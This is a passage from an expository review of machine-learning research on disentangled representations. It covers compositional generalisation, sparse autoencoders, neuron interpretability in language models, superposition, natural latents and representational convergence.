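During the first 20,000 training steps, the reasoning networks were more accurate when their representations were more disentangled. By 100,000 steps that correlation had largely gone, and how well the encoder's model reconstructed images was a better predictor of accuracy. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so "fewer examples" here still means as many as 640,000. Locatello and colleagues repeated the test with weakly supervised models in their later work on pairs of photographs, and again found a benefit only with smaller samples.

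The choice of metric also matters, since MIG was only weakly related to accuracy on the puzzles, even early in training. The metrics that best predicted accuracy mostly measure whether each latent variable depends on a single factor, whereas MIG mostly measures whether each factor is captured by a single variable. For this task, at least, keeping lamp and shape in separate variables seems to help more than confining each to a single variable.

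### New combinations of familiar factors

The 2013 prior of multiple explanatory factors suggests that knowledge of one factor should carry over to unseen combinations of factors, like the handle on the steel mug. Most of the experiments above don't test this, because training covers all the combinations. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested it in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* by leaving some combinations out of training.

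One of their datasets consists of white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. For an easy test, they divided each factor into three bins, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and removed one combination, small ellipses in one corner at certain angles. For a harder test, they removed every square from the right half of the image, about a sixth of the data. The training data still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. After training, the models had to reconstruct the missing images.

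Montero and colleagues tried ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs at several strengths, and reported the most disentangled of three runs for each. Every model passed the easy test and failed the hard one. When the correct output was a square on the right, the entangled models tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones produced the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. A second dataset, of coloured objects in a room, showed the same pattern. Passing the easy test is poor evidence of recombination, since a model can do so by imitating very similar training images.

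Imperfect disentangling didn't cause the failure. In another version of the experiment, the researchers removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factors directly, but it still could not draw the missing squares. They also trained a model on a task that required it to control separate factors. Montero and colleagues report that this produced high disentanglement, but it didn't solve the problem either.

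This result does not refute the prior, which is a claim about the world. The prior holds for this dataset by construction, because a square is the same shape on either side of the picture. But separating the factors did not make the network use them separately. Many decoders fit the training images equally well but produce different images for squares on the right, and ordinary training does not favour the one that simply moves the square across.

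Recognising new combinations is hard too. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) describes classifiers that had to identify unseen pairings of shape and size from VAE representations. Accuracy was essentially at chance on two datasets. On a third, some models reached nearly 30% above chance on an adjusted scale. The same models worked well on new images of familiar combinations. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) cites a separate test of 17 learning approaches, which also generalised much worse on more realistic images and harder combinations.

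Whether disentangling helps may depend largely on whether the factors interact. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentangling and combinatorial generalisation unclear, and identifies interacting factors as the hard case. Light and material interact on the kitchen table, so a network that has learned how the lamp affects white mugs has not necessarily learned how it affects dark ones.

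### Disentangling as a result of learning many tasks

Learning to do many tasks well might also lead a model to separate the factors. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. Their learner receives a series of noisy observations of $D$ hidden factors, scrambled by an unknown function that loses no information. It must answer several yes-or-no questions about the factors at once by giving the correct probability that each answer is yes.

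Every question corresponds to a straight boundary in the space of factors: the answer is yes if $c_i \cdot x > b_i$. After $t$ observations with noise of size $\sigma$, the correct probability is

$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i \cdot \mu - b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the best estimate of the factors, $c_i$ has length 1 and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability therefore gives a distance from the boundary. Say the remaining noise $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ is 0.1, and one question is whether the lamp's position $x_1$ is above zero. An answer of 84% puts the estimate one unit of noise past the boundary, at $x_1 = 0.1$. If another question asks whether $x_1 + x_2$ is above zero, where $x_2$ is the mug's height, an answer of 50% puts the estimate exactly on that boundary, so $x_2 = -0.1$. Anything that answers both questions correctly must contain enough information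 to work out both factors.

The proof requires at least as many tasks as factors, with boundaries that together cover every direction. It also requires noise, because without it the probabilities would all be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of each boundary the factors lie on. If the network's output function is roughly S-shaped, a linear readout can recover the factors from the network's internal state, and the factors' directions become perpendicular when there are many more random tasks than factors.

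Vafidis and colleagues confirmed this in small recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers, using synthetic data. With two factors, they trained a linear readout on three quarters of the factor space and tested it on the remaining quarter. It explained 96% of the variance there, compared with 97% when they trained it on all four quarters. This test is easier than Montero's because the combinations were new only to the readout, not to the network underneath.

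"Disentangled" also has a weaker meaning here, in which factors count as separate if their directions are perpendicular, even if no neuron lines up with them. By that standard, the 45-degree rotation of lamp position and mug height is disentangled. Individual neurons responded to both factors, so a metric such as MIG could give these networks a low score. The tasks don't single out the lamp's direction, because a straight boundary remains straight after a rotation. Multi-task training of this kind therefore recovers the space of factors but not its axes. Identifying the axes takes something more, such as the sparse tasks in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*.

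### Why real networks fall short of the ideal

The theorem describes an optimal learner. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) works out what happens during training in a simpler case, with two concepts that each have two values, such as mug or bowl and lamplight or daylight. Subtracting the average representation of a bowl from that of a mug gives a "mug direction", which can be calculated separately for each kind of light. Yang and colleagues measure the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if the mug direction is the same in both kinds of light.

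The difference between mug and bowl has a part that stays the same when the light changes and a part that reverses. Call the ratio of their strengths $\nu$. For a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output weights always adapt fully to the rest, the alignment ends up at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

where $\nu_x$ is the ratio in the inputs and $\nu_y$ the ratio in the training targets. Labels that name the object and the light separately have $\nu_y = 0$, so $\alpha$ reaches 1 however messy the images are. With $\nu_x = 0.5$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, it stops at 0.67. Predicting the next word is likely to have a nonzero $\nu_y$, because the word that actually follows is only one sample from many possibilities.

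Depth helps when the targets are cleaner than the inputs. Small initial weights let alignment come close to 1 during training and stay there for a long time, even if it would eventually fall. Nonlinearities hinder alignment. Yang and colleagues prove that two common types can't increase a positive alignment in very wide networks. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, even perfectly clean targets no longer guarantee an alignment of 1 if the inputs are messy enough.

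These are reasons to expect imperfect alignment in practice, and alignment in a convolutional network trained on images of coloured objects did level off well below 1. In the same study, removing a nonlinearity just before the point of measurement in Gemma 4, an open language model, raised alignment for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, such as the difference between English and Spanish words. However, linear classifiers transferred to new cases only about one percentage point better on average.

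### What newer methods still need to know

Methods built specifically for disentangling have improved since 2019. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) encode two images, swap some of their latent variables, and train the encoder so that the mixture decodes to a realistic image from which the encoder can recover the same mixture. They measure disentanglement with DCI, which is high when each latent variable is important for predicting only one factor. Their method scored 0.837 on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated rooms, compared with 0.723 for the best earlier method in their comparison. It also scored highest on two other datasets, but with only 0.458 and 0.365.

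The method doesn't need labels for the factors, but its designer must know what type of factor to look for. A scene has one overall style, so a mixture of two images must take its style from one of them, but it can contain objects from both. Jung and colleagues build this difference into the rule for swapping. When they applied the object rule to Shapes3D, whose factors are attributes such as colour and size, DCI fell from 0.887 to 0.127. To separate style and objects at once, they had to specify in advance which latent variables were for style.

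Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, test a method that requires more advance knowledge. They train an encoder on its original task and also train it to predict a set of distinctions that the designer expects later tasks to need. On new tasks that did depend on those distinctions, the extra training raised the average score by 0.17 when there were at most 16 labelled examples per category. With full labels the gain was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. On Shapes3D, where the later tasks called for other distinctions, the same kind of training lowered the score with few labels by 0.04.

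Meng and colleagues also showed that a representation can retain all the information and still be nearly useless. When they reversibly scrambled a trained representation in the same way for every example, a new classifier still scored about 0.41. When they scrambled each example differently, the score fell to 0.015, and undoing the scrambling restored it. Bengio, Courville and Vincent had recommended keeping as many factors as possible because designers rarely know which ones will matter, but the largest gains in these experiments came when designers did know.

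## Do trained networks separate factors, and do different networks find the same ones?

Large language models are trained to predict text, not to disentangle factors, so any separation of factors inside them is a by-product. To look for it, researchers record a model's *activations*, the values its internal units take while it processes an input. Anthropic (2023) reported that many of these units, or *neurons*, don't stand for a single concept but are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

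### Superposition

The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper in Anthropic's online series Transformer Circuits Thread, studied this in small networks trained on artificial data.

Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three features as arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the active features read half what they should. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme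 therefore depends on features rarely being active together, as the 2013 sparsity prior assumes.

The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the 45-degree rotation of lamp position and mug height, both neurons respond to both factors, even though two neurons are enough to represent two factors separately.

### Reading a network with sparse coding

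A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations $a$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form, it minimises

$$\|a - Wh\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1,$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $h$. This is the sparse coding objective from the 2013 paper with activations in place of photographs, a continuity that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. An encoder network computes $h$ directly, and the dictionary usually has many more columns than $a$ has numbers. Many recent SAEs are of the TopK type, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $h$. In all of them, sparsity serves to interpret a network that has already finished training.

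SAEs also rely on addition, which Bengio and colleagues considered too weak for combining patterns in images. Addition is more plausible for activations, since the tenth prior is that high-level factors have simple, typically linear, relations. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt found these directions by optimisation, so the model may never use them in normal operation. Hewitt replies that there is no better reason to consider directions from SAEs natural.

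Even if activations are sums of features, a sparse and accurate reconstruction can use the wrong ones. Suppose a model represents "mug" and "lamplight" by two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1. In the tea drinkers' kitchen they usually occur together, giving the activation $u + v$. An SAE with separate entries for $u$ and $v$ uses each at strength 1, so $\|h\|_1 = 2$. An SAE with a single entry for "mug by lamplight", $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs the activation equally well with $\|h\|_1 = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty on $\|h\|_1$ therefore favours the combined feature, even if the model processes mugs and lamplight separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

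### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs find the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

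Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 features, trained on the open language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across random seeds. Smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%, and with nine seeds about 35% of features still appeared in only one run. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so they are not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the other run responded to something else.

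SAEs with the $\|h\|_1$ penalty shared more features than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a definitive list of the model's features.

More training data also helps different SAEs find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With one type of SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 25 million,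 so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have settled. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will eventually match as the data grows, but the proof assumes that the best possible SAE has a unique set of features, which is the point in dispute.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that a stable dictionary is not enough either, because two SAEs with the same dictionary can still disagree about which features are present. Suppose a dictionary contains the four directions $u$, $v$, $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ in a plane. If an SAE can use any two of them, with positive or negative strengths, it can write the activation $2u + v$ exactly in six ways, one for each pair. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore use different pairs for the same activation.

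To reduce this ambiguity, they allowed features to have negative strengths, penalised overlap between directions likely to be active together, and tried an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. On artificial data with independently drawn feature directions, the overlap between the sets of features that two runs used for the same input rose from 0.11 for a standard TopK SAE to 0.997 with all three changes. On Pythia 160M, it rose from 0.40 to 0.63 with negative strengths alone, but was 0.53 when the penalty was added and 0.38 with all three changes.

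Nelson and colleagues measure agreement between runs because nobody knows a language model's true concepts. But two SAEs could agree and both be wrong, for example if both learned a single feature for "mug by lamplight" instead of separate features for the mug and the lighting.

### A test with known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by choosing the concepts in advance. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, ran them through two language models, and compared several types of SAE. Most SAE features were sensitive to only one concept, which is one part of disentangling. But most concepts were spread over many features, and a classifier's accuracy generally levelled off only once it used about ten of them.

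The team then set the feature that best matched a concept to five times its highest value in the training data, and checked how the model's final layer represented every concept. The target concept usually changed as intended, but several unrelated concepts changed too. With a standard SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the change in the target was on average only a quarter of the total change in the other concepts. That total covers several concepts, so the change in any one of them was smaller than the total, and pushing features so far beyond their usual range may have caused some of the unintended change. The highest average ratio in the study was 0.84, for a TopK SAE on a smaller model.

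Changing two features at once had almost exactly the same effect as changing each separately and adding the results, so these side effects did not come from interactions between features. It is as if a dial for the mug's height also moved the lamp by a fixed amount.

One of the SAEs, the *sparse shift autoencoder*, learns from the differences between pairs of inputs in which some concepts change. It resembles the earlier method of learning from pairs of photographs and has a similar guarantee. As the theory predicts, it identified concepts about equally well however strongly they were correlated in the training data. Even so, it did not give clean control over individual concepts, with average selectivity scores between 0.29 and 0.50.

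Most SAE studies have no known concepts to check features against. Many rely on written descriptions of the features, scoring each description by how well it predicts when its feature is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that such scores can be high even for random structure.

### The dispute over single neurons

An SAE is only necessary if the neurons are hard to interpret, and several groups now doubt that the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks are. These blocks are small networks within each layer that take input from the *residual stream*, a shared running list of numbers, and add their output to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.

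In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that much apparent polysemanticity is a neuron's original meaning branching out. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

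The essay also revisits the image classifier in which researchers first described superposition. After architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with no change in model size or data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. This is good evidence that poor architecture caused much of the original problem. The 90% figure is weaker evidence because, as Cammarata acknowledges, it depends on how many weak activations the auditors include and what they count as one job.

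In a companion paper published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small expert networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

This measures sparsity, and a representation can be very sparse without being disentangled. In the kitchen with ten lamp positions, ten shapes and ten materials, a network could give each of the 1,000 combinations its own neuron. Only 0.1% of the neurons would be active for any photograph, but moving the lamp would switch one neuron off and another on, and no neuron would represent the lamp's position alone.

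Other tests by Tigges and colleagues bear more directly on disentangling. They traced how neurons affect one another, grouped each neuron's activations by their role, and found that most neurons had only one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Written descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart. The commentator testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked whether the results would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. A description that fits ordinary text may fail on the inputs that matter most for safety.

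What a neuron adds to the model's output may be easier to understand than what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic because it fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. This result bears directly on disentangling, but only on whether each neuron carries one concept. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts.

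A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity measurement to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
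| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left a shared expert that processes every token untouched. With that expert's neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

These numbers are not enough to support the claim in the reply's title. A model that needs 286,000 neurons for one token takes a lot of work to interpret, but each neuron could still have a single function, and a larger model may use more concepts. According to the reply, the 90% claim has yet to be tested.

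Clean neurons would not rule out superposition either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe neurons as polysemantic, and argue that compressing features through the residual stream creates misleading connections even between clean ones.

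### The fractured skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues give a reason to doubt that good performance implies well-separated factors. They propose that conventional training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. "Fractured" means a network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as one way of adding numbers for calculus and another for physics. "Entangled" means mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, so that changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage behind them.

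Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing which ones to breed from. A small network generates each image by taking the coordinates of a pixel and outputting its colour. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Since the input is just a position, they could display the activity of every hidden neuron as an image and compare how the two networks built the picture.

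The two networks produced matching outputs, but the evolved one had largely separate, reusable parts, while the trained one was disorganised. When the researchers varied the networks' weights, the better-organised networks were much better at varying a single underlying concept in the picture. This shows that a network's behaviour does not determine its internal organisation.

Kumar and colleagues' result is much weaker evidence about language models. Each network draws a single picture, so the trained one had no second task that would favor re-using a part, whereas the earlier results on multi-task learning suggest that many tasks can encourage separation. The evolved network also grew gradually from smaller ones that had drawn a variety of images. Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain and do not claim that every use of gradient descent has the same result. The neuron that adds "John"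 in two unrelated contexts is a small counterexample from a real language model, because the model uses one part where a fractured network would have two.

### Natural latents

Although different networks can organise the same behaviour very differently, they may still share concepts. Bengio, Courville and Vincent suggested that people named categories because of statistical structure in the world, which other learners could also discover. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell made a version of this idea precise with *natural latents*.

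Take two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* requires the observations to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

*Redundancy* requires that each observation alone be enough to work out $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Suppose someone photographs the same piece of crockery twice, moving the lamp to a random position each time. If both photographs show its shape and material and have nothing else in common, then shape and material together form a natural latent. The lamp's position is not part of it, because one photograph gives no information about where the lamp was in the other.

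Suppose a second learner predicts the same pairs of photographs with a different latent variable, $M$, which satisfies mediation. Once $M$ is known, the photographs are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal $\Lambda$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. $\Lambda$ is therefore constant once $M$ is known, which means that $M$ determines $\Lambda$. If $M$ is also natural, $\Lambda$ determines $M$ by the same argument, so each learner's variable can be translated into the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for conditions that hold only approximately.

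This is a strong guarantee when it applies, but it requires the learners to agree on their predictions, and a natural latent may not exist. For example, if the mug's handle is hidden in one photograph, that photograph no longer determines the shape. The guarantee also covers shape and material only together. Any reversible mixing of the two also satisfies both conditions, so one learner could store them separately while the other stores two mixtures. Pairs of different objects that share a shape but not a material would make shape a natural latent on its own, but the learners would then need to know, or be able to work out, which kind of pair they were looking at.

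### Similar geometry, different axes

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They gave three reasons. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so two of them are more likely to share a good one. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions.

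In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) reviews the experiments and concludes that models trained for similar tasks sometimes show some kind of convergence, but that it is unclear how far the convergence hypothesis holds. Cifuentes also tests the idea mathematically using *transducers*, simple models of a world that has hidden states and responds to actions with observations. In general, two transducers can behave identically without having similar internal structure. But if two linear transducers use as few dimensions as possible and make sufficiently similar predictions, their structures can differ only in proportion to the difference in predictions, after a suitable linear change of coordinates. This supports convergence in neural networks only if they contain something like a transducer of this kind, which no experiment has yet shown.

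Huh and colleagues' measure of similarity can miss a change of coordinates that matters a great deal for disentangling. It checks whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. If one network stores the lamp's position and the mug's height in separate neurons, and a second stores the two mixtures produced by the 45-degree rotation, each photograph has exactly the same neighbours in both, because a rotation leaves every distance unchanged. The networks would get a perfect similarity score, although no neuron in the second stands for the lamp's position or the mug's height.

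SAEs show a similar pattern. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues that found similar feature spaces in different language models, even though individual features differed. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features that change with the seed tend to fall within the same small subspaces from run to run, but in different directions.

To show that two networks share a factor, a researcher would have to change that factor alone. For example, if only the lamp lighting an object moves, one part of each network's representation should change while the parts for shape and material stay the same. This should hold for steel bowls as well as white mugs.
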